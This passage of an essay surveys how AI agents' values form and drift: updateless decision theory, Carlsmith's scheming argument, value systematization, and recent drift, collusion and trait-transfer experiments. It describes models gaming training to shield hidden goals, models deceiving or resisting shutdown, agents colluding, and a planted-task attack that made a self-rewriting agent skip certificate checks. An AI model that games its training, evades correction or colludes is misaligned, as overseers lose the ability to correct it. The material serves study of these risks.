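
Suppose Alice commits to daring without ever having thought of crazy predictors, and the possibility occurs to her only when she sees the predictor dare. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new idea and crashes. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had if it had been aware of the possibility from the start. If Alice decides that c should have been 0.5, daring is worth −4.5 under the revised prior, and she swerves.

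She is still updateless about everything else. If she decides that c should have been 0.1, daring is worth −0.1, which is better than −1. So she will dare and crash, even though she can now infer that the predictor is crazy, since a normal one would have swerved.

Other agents can also exploit open-mindedness. If a normal predictor knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, it can dare to make her think of them, and she then gets −1 instead of 1. *Open-minded updatelessness* describes a second version that does not revise its policy when doing so would make it exploitable. That version can crash into a predictor that really is crazy, and the essay favors the first.

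In the comments, Kokotajlo objected that the race starts again, because agents can commit to crazy strategies so that others will revise their priors. The reply was that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about such opponents from the beginning. That defends her reasoning, but agents would still have a motive to commit early, as Kokotajlo argued.

The essay leaves open whether agents should be open-minded about their values. The farm system would need such open-mindedness to take seriously an owner's wish for wetland, which was not on its original list. The essay also names conditions under which an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded, such as when it expects open-mindedness to give it preferences it does not currently endorse. An agent that objects to such changes would have a reason to stop considering new possibilities, much as a realistic agent has a reason to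 remove its own learning process.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless agents, doubts that any repair can remove the trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond well to its situation, but others can exploit that dependence. In the comments on Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, since it can learn anything and still act as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self must still decide which information may influence which actions. That decision always depends on the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors will decide differently and may come into conflict.

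Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. A task such as beating a human at Go gets easier as a system improves, but beating a copy of itself does not, because the opponent improves too. He thinks bargaining between superintelligent systems may be more like playing against a copy.

One commenter proposed a compromise in which the agent updates on the results of its own computations but not on what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still cooperate with agents that predict it. It would lose in muggings based on mathematical facts, but the commenter expected these to be rare. Soto responded that computation and observation are not sharply distinct, and that other agents might not adopt the same restraint. In another design, a small, slow-learning agent recommends policies to a larger one. The larger agent keeps to a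 policy for a long time, but the small agent can eventually change its mind. This design gives up some of the benefits of commitment to avoid committing permanently to an early mistake.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* suggests an evidential agent that chooses its commitments using everything it currently knows. This agent could also bind itself too early if it could rewrite itself from the moment it was created. The essay advises against giving a new agent that ability unless someone can undo the changes and restart it.

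### Is the problem urgent?

In the discussion of logical updatelessness, one participant argued that other alignment problems deserve attention first. He granted that a poor decision theory or a prior chosen after too much thought would do some harm, but he thought failing to make a system's search and learning serve the intended goals was far more likely to be fatal. He also thought those problems looked easier to make progress on, and that a better decision theory would do little to solve them. He added that a better understanding of AI systems built for limited tasks might make much of decision theory unnecessary.

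This reply is about priorities and is consistent with the claim that early beliefs can bind an agent. It is most convincing if people can delay the agent's lasting commitments until they understand them better. But a system that can rewrite itself while it still knows little may make its first bad commitment before anyone has worked out a better decision theory.

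## When a trained system's values settle

Every agent discussed so far started with a utility function or a prior that someone could write down, but developers of modern AI systems write neither. They take a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and run it on many tasks. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) keeps changing the weights slightly in whatever direction increases reward. The network's values are the tendencies this process produces.

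Those tendencies may be only loosely connected when the system can first think about them. *Sharp Left Turn*, a forum post about sudden gains in capability, describes a network in training as a "fuzzy collection" of algorithms and rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goals. The parts that help most with the task persist, and the whole network comes to behave more like them. A farm system trained this way might have separate habits of watering in dry weather, buying the cheapest spray and avoiding whatever the owners last complained about.

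It is less clear when such a system's values become fixed. This could happen when training stops changing them, or when the system decides what its habits have in common and starts to pursue that instead.

### The crystallization hypothesis

A system that understood its own training might try to stop that training from changing its goals. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the usual argument that it would succeed.

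1. Training gives a model a goal that extends beyond the episode, the stretch of activity that training scores.
2. The model comes to understand that it is in training, and that SGD will change its goal if the goal leads to low scores.
3. It expects its goal to be better served if later versions of itself still have it. This is the reasoning behind the theorem on goal preservation.
4. It therefore tries to score as highly as it can, whatever its goal is. Carlsmith calls this training-gaming.
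5. SGD now has nothing to gain by changing the goal, so it only makes the model more capable.
6. After training, the model or others with similar goals gain enough power to make the effort worthwhile.

The fifth step is the crystallization hypothesis. Carlsmith quotes an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A model that designs drugs has become curious about physics and wants to run huge particle collider experiments one day. The model behaves as helpfully as possible so that training won't remove its curiosity.

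The hypothesis can be written in terms of slopes. Suppose that some weights, g, hold the model's goal and the others, c, hold its skills. Let J(g, c) be its average reward. SGD changes each group in proportion to its effect on the reward:

$$\Delta g \propto \frac{\partial J}{\partial g}, \qquad \Delta c \propto \frac{\partial J}{\partial c}$$

While the model openly pursues its goal, g, a different goal might earn more reward, so SGD changes g. Once the model games its training, it aims for reward whatever its goal is, so the gradient with respect to g falls to zero and only the model's skills keep improving.

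Suppose the trained farm system values harvests for their own sake, and in May it realizes that the owners will retrain any system that harms the trout. It protects the trout until training ends but still values only harvests. If the hypothesis is right, its values settled in May, before it built any successor. After that, the owners' complaints could change its behavior but not its goal.

### Why good performance may not protect a goal

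Carlsmith doubts that a goal would be this safe. The argument works best if goals and skills occupy separate parts of the network, but in a messier mind the same impulses, tastes and patterns of attention may belong to both. He imagines an altruist with no interest in bricks who agrees to stack them in the desert for a million years in exchange for many billions of dollars from a trillionaire to spend on good causes. Meanwhile, a machine keeps adjusting the altruist's brain to make successful stacking more likely.

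According to the crystallization hypothesis, if the altruist stacks bricks as well as possible, the machine will improve the altruist's skill and leave the values alone. Carlsmith thinks the altruist would more likely come to love good stacking and be revolted by misplaced bricks. His example relies on intuitions about human brains, and a network might separate its goals from its skills more than a brain does. But the strict hypothesis requires them to be almost completely separate.

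Gaming the training also takes effort, because the model has to think about its training, work out that it should play along and keep checking whether it is safe to stop. A model that simply liked the task would save this effort and might score slightly higher, so SGD might replace the hidden goal with a liking for the task.

Carlsmith credits another objection to Katja Grace. If a very wide range of goals would lead a model to game its training, reward gives SGD no basis for favoring one of them over another. SGD could turn a model that secretly wants paperclips into one that secretly wants staples without any loss of reward. In the formula, a slope of zero means that reward neither pushes the goal away nor holds it in place, so other influences on training, such as methods that favor simpler networks, could move it. A model that foresaw this would have little reason to game its training.

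In a looser version of the hypothesis, the goal keeps changing after the model starts gaming, but more slowly. The model might accept these changes. If it wants paperclips and expects to end up wanting only blue ones, its later self will waste some resources on paint but still make paperclips. Even a large change may be acceptable if the alternative is worse. An altruist trapped in the desert might stack bricks willingly, because after a failed escape the machine would alter the altruist's brain even more. Carlsmith is unsure how large the changes would be. He suspects that if the goal kept changing, strong pressure for reward would change it greatly, until it was simply a love of the task.

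A model might also try to protect its goal directly. It could adopt a policy of checking whether it still wants paperclips and performing badly if it doesn't, so that any change to the goal would reduce its reward. But SGD might remove the policy along with the goal. The model would also have to detect tiny changes, since SGD works by small steps, and Carlsmith thinks detecting them would be hard for any model that wasn't wildly superhuman.

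Carlsmith notes in a later essay that experimenters have found language models that deceive people or resist shutdown, mostly in pursuit of recognizable goals such as being helpful or harmless. This behavior supports the idea that models will try to guard their goals, but the objections concern whether they would succeed.

### Early goals in maze-running agents

An early goal might also survive without any effort to protect it. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using small networks that had no means of understanding their training. Each agent moved through 8-by-8 mazes, which it saw as images. It earned 1 point for reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. An attempt ended after 200 steps if the agent hadn't reached the goal.

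The goals were 12 objects, in three colors and four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained a copy of each agent on each of eight red or black objects for another 3 million steps, for a total of 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, an object that gave no reward, in at least some of their mazes.

To find out what the agents had come to value, Brown and Young put them in new mazes that each contained two objects. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colors and shapes that had never been goals, and ran 100 attempts per pair. From the choices they gave each object an Elo rating, as chess players have. If V is an object's rating, the probability that the agent picks A over B is

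$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Ratings fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's favorite in about 90% of the rest, leaving out near ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences in situations for which nobody had trained them.

These preferences depended on an agent's whole training. An agent that learned to pursue blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal rated much higher than in comparable agents never trained on them.

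An earlier value could also keep a new one from forming. When an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses, its preference for red grew stronger, but it came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Reversing the order of two goals often changed the agent's final preferences if the goals shared a feature, but had little effect if they shared none.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent's values by ten numbers, w, although the network itself has 4.8 million weights. Training on a goal raises the value of that goal until it reaches a level at which further training has no effect. If training continues to that point, the numbers change as follows:

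$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi$$

Here φ lists the goal's features, v is the value the agent already gives the goal, and 1/τ is the level at which training stops. The matrix S describes how noticeable each feature is and which features the network tends to confuse.

In the simplest case, all features are equally noticeable and the network never confuses them. Training then divides whatever value the goal still lacks equally between its color and its shape. The results below assume that training stops at a value of 2 and that the agent starts with no preferences.

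| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After training on red diamonds, the agent already gives a red cross a value of 1 because it is red. Training has to add only one more point, so crosses get half the value they would otherwise have had. The second stage doesn't lower the value of diamonds, because its mazes contain none. If a diamond were present as a distractor, the agent would lose reward by chasing it, and training would lower the value of diamonds.

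The same thing could happen to the farm system. If it first learned to value cheap harvests, and the owners later trained it on a farm where cheap harvests and healthy trout went together, it might score well without learning to care about trout. The old value would survive because it was enough to earn good scores, and tests on that farm would not show the difference.

Brown and Young also compared how well several methods predicted the agents' choices. They measured each method's error as the distance between its predictions and the agents' actual choices.

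| Method | Error on all 298 agents | Error on two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Assuming random choice | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, so early training matters, but ignoring the order of the stages makes them only slightly worse. In most cases, a value lasted because the agent had trained on it at some point, and whether that was at the beginning mattered less. This finding is weaker than the claim that an agent's first values shape everything it learns later.

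Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm, one type of task and at most two stages, and trained each agent only once. They suggest that much longer training might make earlier values less important. None of their agents could reflect on its values or choose a successor.

### What a system makes of its own tendencies

A system that can reflect may decide that its separate tendencies are all instances of something more general. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo defines this as learning to represent one's previous values as examples or special cases of "other simpler and more broadly-scoped values". His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with moral intuitions much like other people's but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, a goal that accounts for many of those intuitions and overrules some.

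Ngo expects systematization to involve a trade-off between simplicity and preserving existing values, which he calls conservatism. The same starting values can lead to quite different results. An AI system that values obedience and human morality might come to value whatever people would have wanted in some idealized setting. One that values emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy, might come to value influence over them. Similarly, the farm system's habit of avoiding complaints could turn into concern for what the owners want, or into a desire to keep them from complaining, which might lead it to hide the dead trout.

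On this account, broad values last, and the original values survive only as a means to them. This change might not happen until long after training. Ngo compares an AI system to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. An unfamiliar situation could similarly prompt a system to systematize its values, so tests in familiar situations wouldn't reveal the result.

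But Ngo doesn't describe a single moment after which values can't change. Value concretization, as he calls it, works in the opposite direction. A system that values acquiring resources may end up valuing just money if it trains only where money is the sole resource. Similarly, if a system behaves well for the sake of a hidden goal that rarely affects what it does, it might lose that goal and come to value good behavior directly. Ngo also doubts that values would shrink to something absurdly simple, because the system's earlier versions would find such a goal alien and resist the change.

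*Value Formation*, a forum post by Ruthenis, gives reflection a more decisive role. In this model, training first produces heuristics, which are simple rules that respond to particular features, and later a general ability to search for plans. The heuristics hold useful knowledge in a form that the search can't access, so the system has to infer what each one seems to be for, then look for a smaller set of goals that would explain them. Ruthenis calls this value compilation. For example, someone who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows might conclude that he really values status, and then happily exchange both for a yacht and champagne.

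The resulting values depend on the order in which the agent combines its tendencies. In Ruthenis's example, a person likes looking at spiders, likes reading about them and wants to flee when one is near, all with equal strength. If the person lives where spiders are rare, the two likings combine into a general fondness for spiders that is roughly twice as strong as either. If the person then moves to a country full of spiders, this fondness may suppress the fear completely. If all three tendencies had been active from the start, the person might have decided that spiders are interesting but frightening.

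For the farm system, the owners' first complaint about the trout would be the equivalent of moving house. If the system had already combined its habits of watering well and buying cheaply into a goal of efficient production, that goal might override its habit of heeding complaints. If it had waited until August to form a goal, the same habits could have produced one that gave more weight to the owners' approval.

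Ruthenis identifies several points at which the process could stop. Some heuristics may affect reflection itself, and an agent that endorses one of them may stop compilation partway, as people do when they decide to follow certain rules regardless of the consequences. A very capable system could also write its compiled goal into its own weights. It would then keep the goal it had reached when it gained that ability.

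If developers freeze a model's weights, its conclusions about its values might be easier to revise, at least until the model can change the weights itself. In people, a compiled value becomes a habit, and the original tendencies may fade because the new habit now gets the reinforcement. A model with frozen weights keeps its original heuristics, so it can take a mistaken goal apart and compile a better one.

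A commenter on *Value Formation* doubted that the search process would ever take over from the heuristics, and expected the heuristics to keep directing the search. The commenter also thought a utility function is better understood as a way of weighing options in a given context than as a single target pursued everywhere. If that is right, a system might reflect for a long time and still have many separate values. Its successor would then inherit a set of habits and their relative strengths rather than a finished goal.

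### Goals and a sudden rise in capability

Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities rise rapidly and extend far beyond what it was trained on. *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* claims that a sufficiently safe goal would persist forever if developers could instill it before that point. The system would protect its goal, just as people try to protect human values from the future. It would still have to work out what the goal means given its improved understanding of the world. The values that last would thus be those it held just before the rise, interpreted with that improved understanding.

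The post considers this good news, because developers would have to align only a system of roughly human ability. But it also warns that such a system would be about as flawed as people are, and might misunderstand what it "really" wants and make some of those misunderstandings permanent. It might even begin by building a more powerful successor with different goals, just because it thought at the time that this was a good idea.

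Commenters disputed the comparison with human history. One argued that modern people and people from 500 years ago, who burned cats alive for entertainment, would each run the galaxy terribly by the other's standards. Another replied that the two groups might agree after enough reflection. The author later became less confident and came to think that even two people alive today would probably end up with different utility functions if each fully worked out their values.

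Soares is more pessimistic in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicts that when a system's capabilities extend to new domains, its alignment will not. Both views can be right if the goal itself stays the same. A system that learned to value full barns might serve its owners well while filling barns was all it could do. Once it could take over the local water supply or persuade neighbors to sell their land, the same goal might lead it to do things its owners never wanted.

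### Would an AI system repair its own goals?

In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can't count on a wiser system to notice and correct such faults. A system able to change itself would fix its flaws, but it would use its current idea of what a flaw is. A serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably become more dangerous, not kinder. Some people resolve inner conflicts in favor of kindness, but they rely on human motives to do it, while an AI system would rely on whatever odd drives its training had produced.

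Reflection could also remove good values the system already had. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a system with something like human curiosity, which might decide it would do better to replace the feeling with an efficient calculation of what information is worth. They think a reflecting system could undo developers' early progress toward humane goals "in an afternoon". Similarly, if the farm system regarded its habit of asking the owners what they want as a crude way of avoiding trouble, it might replace the habit with a forecast of which decisions they would notice.

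Carlsmith agrees it is quite plausible that AI systems' motives will remain strange, and he grants that an extremely powerful system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals would leave almost nothing of value to people. But he denies that developers have to build such systems. They could aim for systems that follow instructions safely and whose most important motives concern their own actions rather than the distant future. For example, a system motivated not to lie would refuse to lie now even if telling the truth would lead it to tell five lies later.

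Motives like these don't need to be exactly right or even very human, as long as they rule out dangerous actions in the situations the system actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. He also points out that models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty early in training. Their good behavior has so far carried over fairly well to somewhat unfamiliar situations.

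The book also argues that a system with many strange drives will probably have at least one that can never be fully satisfied, and will therefore want more resources. Carlsmith replies that the system would try to take power only if this desire outweighed its reluctance to act wrongly and its fear of failing. That might well happen if taking power were easy, but he expects people to be able to restrict the options of systems with intermediate abilities.

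He concedes that this approach has serious weaknesses. Some systems will have to pursue long-term results because people will want them to, and a capable system may find a harmful plan that breaks none of its rules. Strange motives also make it harder to predict how a system will behave in new situations. He calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives in systems smarter than people, and wants any reliance on them to be brief.

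The two sides partly address different stages of development. Carlsmith mainly considers systems that still work under human restrictions, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe what happens once a system can freely remake itself. Carlsmith's evidence about good behavior comes from models that can't yet do that, so we can learn little from it about which of their motives they would choose to keep.

A rule about one's own actions may also be hard to pass on. As with quantilization, a system that refuses to lie has no automatic reason to build a successor that refuses to lie. The rule would carry over to later generations only if it also covered building successors, or if the people instructing the system required every successor to have it.

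## What experiments show about drift over repeated updates

Researchers use the word "drift" for at least three kinds of change. An agent may behave differently near the end of a long task than at the start, even though nobody has altered it. An agent may also change between tasks because it rewrites its memory, instructions or weights. A new model may also differ from the older model that helped make it. Only the last two kinds involve a successor. Most experiments on all three measure wording or behavior, and either can change while an agent's values stay the same.

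### Drift within one long task

An agent can become less likely to follow a rule in its instructions over the course of a single job. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested this with three coding models, GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each model handled 12 requests for changes to a small software project, under a rule that favored one value over another. One rule required the model to send customer records to an analytics system without anonymizing them, on the grounds that an agreement authorized this. In half of the conditions, the code contained comments arguing against the rule, some written like tips from a colleague and others like warnings from auditors.

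Saebo and colleagues ran each condition ten times. A program scored every step by searching the new code for a fixed pattern. Code that switched anonymizing on counted as a violation of the rule about customer records. GPT-5 mini followed this rule when there were no comments but broke it almost every time when there were. Another rule told it to save time by skipping a security check. When comments argued for the check, its violation rate reached 100% by the ninth step.

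The same pressure had little effect in the opposite direction on GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5, which rarely broke a rule that protected privacy or security, even when comments argued for convenience. Grok Code Fast 1, however, gave up privacy when the comments favored more useful data.

This two-way comparison comes closer to measuring values than a count of broken rules does, because a model that was just forgetting its instructions would break both kinds of rule about equally often. The imbalance suggests that the values of GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 favor privacy and security over speed or convenience, although one set of comments may also have been more persuasive than the other. Some violations were probably mistakes. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes failed to include passwords that a rule told them to include, even without any pressure, and a second model that checked for deliberate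 violations did not confirm that these were deliberate.

The models were moving toward values they already had from training, though someone who wrote the rule would call this drift. The effect could still reach a successor, because an agent that wrote its successor at the ninth step of a task might give it different rules than it would have at the first. Saebo and colleagues did not test this.

### Agents that learn from their own history

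*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents see a record of past choices and the rewards that followed. The title refers to a point at which rewarded exceptions outweigh an agent's training and its behavior flips.

In the first experiment, models solved math problems either by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. On a hard problem, the tool therefore makes up for its extra 0.5-point penalty if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. On a simple problem, it would have to raise the chance by about 42 percentage points.

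Han and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to use the tool where it helped. They trained one with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rewards answers that score well compared with others to the same question. They then gave the models up to five rounds of simple problems before testing them on hard ones.

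| Model | Tool use with no history | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy with no history | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The two trained versions started ahead of the original Qwen3-4B and finished slightly behind it, but the decline was uneven. The DPO version's accuracy fell to 43.3% after two rounds and was back at 52.2% after three.

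These figures don't show that the models lost the goal of answering correctly. After a run of easy problems, an agent whose goal hadn't changed might wrongly conclude that it no longer needed the tool, and better evidence could correct that belief.

In the second experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B each chose whether to collude over three rounds. In one version, colluders' capital was multiplied by 1.2 if at least four agents colluded and by 0.8 if fewer did, while the others' capital stayed the same. Colluding therefore raises an agent's expected capital if the chance that at least four collude is above one half. Training against collusion at first lowered the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO.

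When collusion needed only two or four agents to succeed, early successes encouraged the others and the collusion rate climbed, but when it needed six or eight, early failures drove the rate down, often almost to zero. In one group of GRPO-trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Chance early results can thus move the same model toward collusion or away from it. But the agents' written reasoning referred to the previous round's result, so they may have changed only their expectations about one another.

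In the third experiment, eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some assigned to raise it and the others to lower it. Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals that went against their roles. A version of Qwen3-4B trained with DPO to keep to its role did so fairly steadily. The score also counted a proposal to leave the number unchanged as a violation, even though the agent might have accepted a reasonable compromise.

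In all these experiments, only the history in the prompt changed from round to round. Deleting it would presumably restore the original behavior. The results therefore show that recent experience can outweigh training, but they don't show a lasting change in any model.

### What the Goal Drift Index measures

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tracked longer sequences of revisions. They gave Qwen3-8B 63 programming tasks, 63 math problems and 63 questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, their software checked its quality, looked for broken rules and wrote a new prompt asking for an improvement, for up to 20 cycles. Sahoo and colleagues describe each cycle as producing an improved model, but the procedure changes only the prompt, not the model's weights.

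Their Goal Drift Index (GDI) measures how far an answer has moved from the first one:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,D_{\text{meaning}} + 0.12\,D_{\text{words}} + 0.21\,D_{\text{format}} + 0.29\,D_{\text{spread}}$$

The software computes the distance in meaning by turning each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and comparing the directions of the two lists. The distance in words depends on how often each answer uses each word. The distance in format is the average relative change in features such as length, number of lines and use of lists, with each feature's change capped at 1. The last distance measures how far a collection of recent answers has moved from the original collection. People labeled a small set of answers as drifted or not, and Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 to match those labels.

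None of the four distances refers to a goal. Suppose the farm system's first answer included the instruction "don't spray near the stream". The table gives invented scores for two later answers.

| Later answer | Meaning | Words | Format | Spread | GDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same plan at twice the length, as a list | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| The original text without the word "don't" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

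The harmless change scores far higher than the one that would kill the trout, because the latter removes only one word and barely affects the text as a whole. An answer that went from wrong to right would also count as drift. The count of missing value words in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* can mislead in a similar way, since a model can drop the word "honesty" from its prompt and stay honest.

Programming scores rose by 18.3% over the cycles and math scores by 16.8%, but truthfulness scores rose by only 3.8%. The average GDI was 0.32 for programming, 0.33 for math and 0.35 for truthfulness. It rose early and leveled off within three to five cycles. In theory, imperfect choices of successor can cause losses that grow exponentially. The leveling off is little evidence against this, because the GDI doesn't measure such losses.

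Sahoo and colleagues also counted broken rules, a better measure of conduct. They found none in programming or math and 170 in the truthfulness tasks, more than half of them fabrications. A model can therefore write better answers while still making things up.

The evidence that the safeguards worked is weak. The software stopped a run once its GDI passed the threshold, which alone would help keep the average low. Sahoo and colleagues say drift would probably have been higher without the safeguards, but they ran no comparison to test this. They also give conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled before the limit.

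Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't detect a fault present from the start. This matters for frozen values. If the farm system initially cared only about cheap harvests, a successor that always gave the same answers would score perfectly, while one that learned to protect the trout might set off the alarm.

### Which parts of an agent change fastest

An agent that runs for months has several parts that can change, and they change at different speeds. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides such an agent into five layers and estimates how fast each one changes, how easily people can inspect and reverse the changes, and how strongly the layer affects the rest of the system. Each estimate runs from 0 to 1. Tallam combines them into a "governance load", which is higher for layers that are harder to supervise:

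$$\text{load} = \frac{\text{speed} \times \text{influence} \times (1 - \text{reversibility})}{\text{ease of inspection} + 0.05}$$

| Layer | Speed | Influence | Reversibility | Ease of inspection | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training on large amounts of text | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training in good behavior | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| The agent's written description of itself | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
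| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Changes to weights while in use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The numbers are illustrations, not measurements. Tallam argues that the agent's description of itself changes fastest but is also the easiest part to read and restore. Memory changes almost as fast, and people can read it but can't easily tell how it will affect later decisions. Weights change more slowly, but people can usually judge the effect of a change only by watching what the agent does.

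Tallam also tested whether restoring the self-description restores the behavior. Tallam first gave GPT-4.1-mini a self-description with instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty, then replaced it with one with instructions to be brief and decisive. Tallam next sent the agent messages from users who wanted quick answers. The agent could store these messages in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memory in place. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated the agent's answers to five difficult requests, such as what to do about a suspicious payment, from 1 to 7 for how strongly each showed the brief, decisive style.

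| Condition | Strength of the decisive style |
|---|---|
| Careful description, no memory | 2.0 |
| Decisive description, no memory | 7.0 |
| Decisive description with memory | 7.0 |
| Careful description restored, memory kept | 5.4 |

Tallam calculates the share of the change that survived as

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

so about two thirds of the shift remained after the agent's description had returned to normal.

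This small experiment used one model and five requests. It also lacked an important comparison with an agent that collected the same memories while it still had the careful description. The stored messages contained requests for speed and few caveats, so an agent that had never had the decisive description might have followed them just as closely. Still, the result shows that memory can counteract a written description, so restoring an agent's instructions may not be enough to undo a bad update. If the farm system's memory held years of praise for cheap harvests, adding "protect the stream" to its instructions might change less than the owners expected.

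### Traits that pass to a new model

Developers often train a new model partly on text from an older one, which can pass on traits nobody intended. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. The sequences contained no reference to cats, but a "student" model trained on them sometimes expressed enthusiasm for cats when asked about its favorite animal. The effect was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and Cloud and colleagues also found it in a smaller open model.

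Controlling what the training text says may do little to stop a preference from passing between models. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher model that preferred a particular animal paraphrased ordinary sentences without changing their meaning. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference could pass even when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal. Gisler and colleagues conclude that people can't detect such transmission from the text's content.

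It is unclear how widely this applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. If that is correct, a successor whose developers trained all its weights might not pick up traits this way. A favorite animal is also very different from a goal that guides plans, although models in earlier experiments passed on some harmful behavior too.

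Where the effect occurs, a student can acquire a preference that its teacher never chose to pass on, which complicates the idea that a parent decides what its successor will value. Timing still matters because the teacher had the preference only while its instructions included it. Numbers written at other times would presumably not have carried it. Similarly, if the farm system generated its successor's training data in spring, the data might carry the system's spring tendencies even if it had described the owners' wishes perfectly.

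Lessons can also persist when a system edits programs instead of training models. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a task-solving agent and its own method of making improvements. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks that an agent could complete only by accepting untrustworthy security certificates.

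In response, the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip the check that normally rejects such certificates. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. The instruction outlasted the conditions that produced it, but it was a line of text, and an agent that had reflected on it might have removed it.

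Repeated training can also strengthen a tendency. In another experiment described in Pu and colleagues' survey, researchers updated a language model three times on news text, and its political bias grew more when a model had written the text than when people had. A successor's values could therefore move away from those its parent had at time t, even if the parent had meant to keep them fixed.

### How far AI systems build their successors

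Systems that revise themselves have improved over short sequences of updates. Pu and colleagues list SICA, a coding agent that edited its own code 15 times and raised its score on 50 programming problems from 17% to as high as 53%. Another system, MASS, changed its own weights and workflows over two cycles. In both cases, people fixed part of the process in advance, such as the rule for choosing which version to build on.

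Hyperagents leaves less fixed, because the agent that does the rewriting can also revise its method for doing so. According to Pu and colleagues, its developers compared it with a version whose method stayed the same, running both for the same number of rounds. This comparison can show whether revising the method produces more capable agents, but not what those agents value.

Much less is known about what happens to values when a system changes its own method of improvement. Pu and colleagues cite a review of 114 studies, 26 of which claimed to improve the improvement procedure itself. Only four of the 26 compared the earlier and later procedures from identical starting points with equal budgets. Most of the evidence from such systems concerns ability. Pu and colleagues found little evidence that tracked ability, behavioral rules and human control together through the same line of successors.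 They consider it an open question whether behavioral requirements survive many revisions of the improvement procedure.

### A test of the central claim

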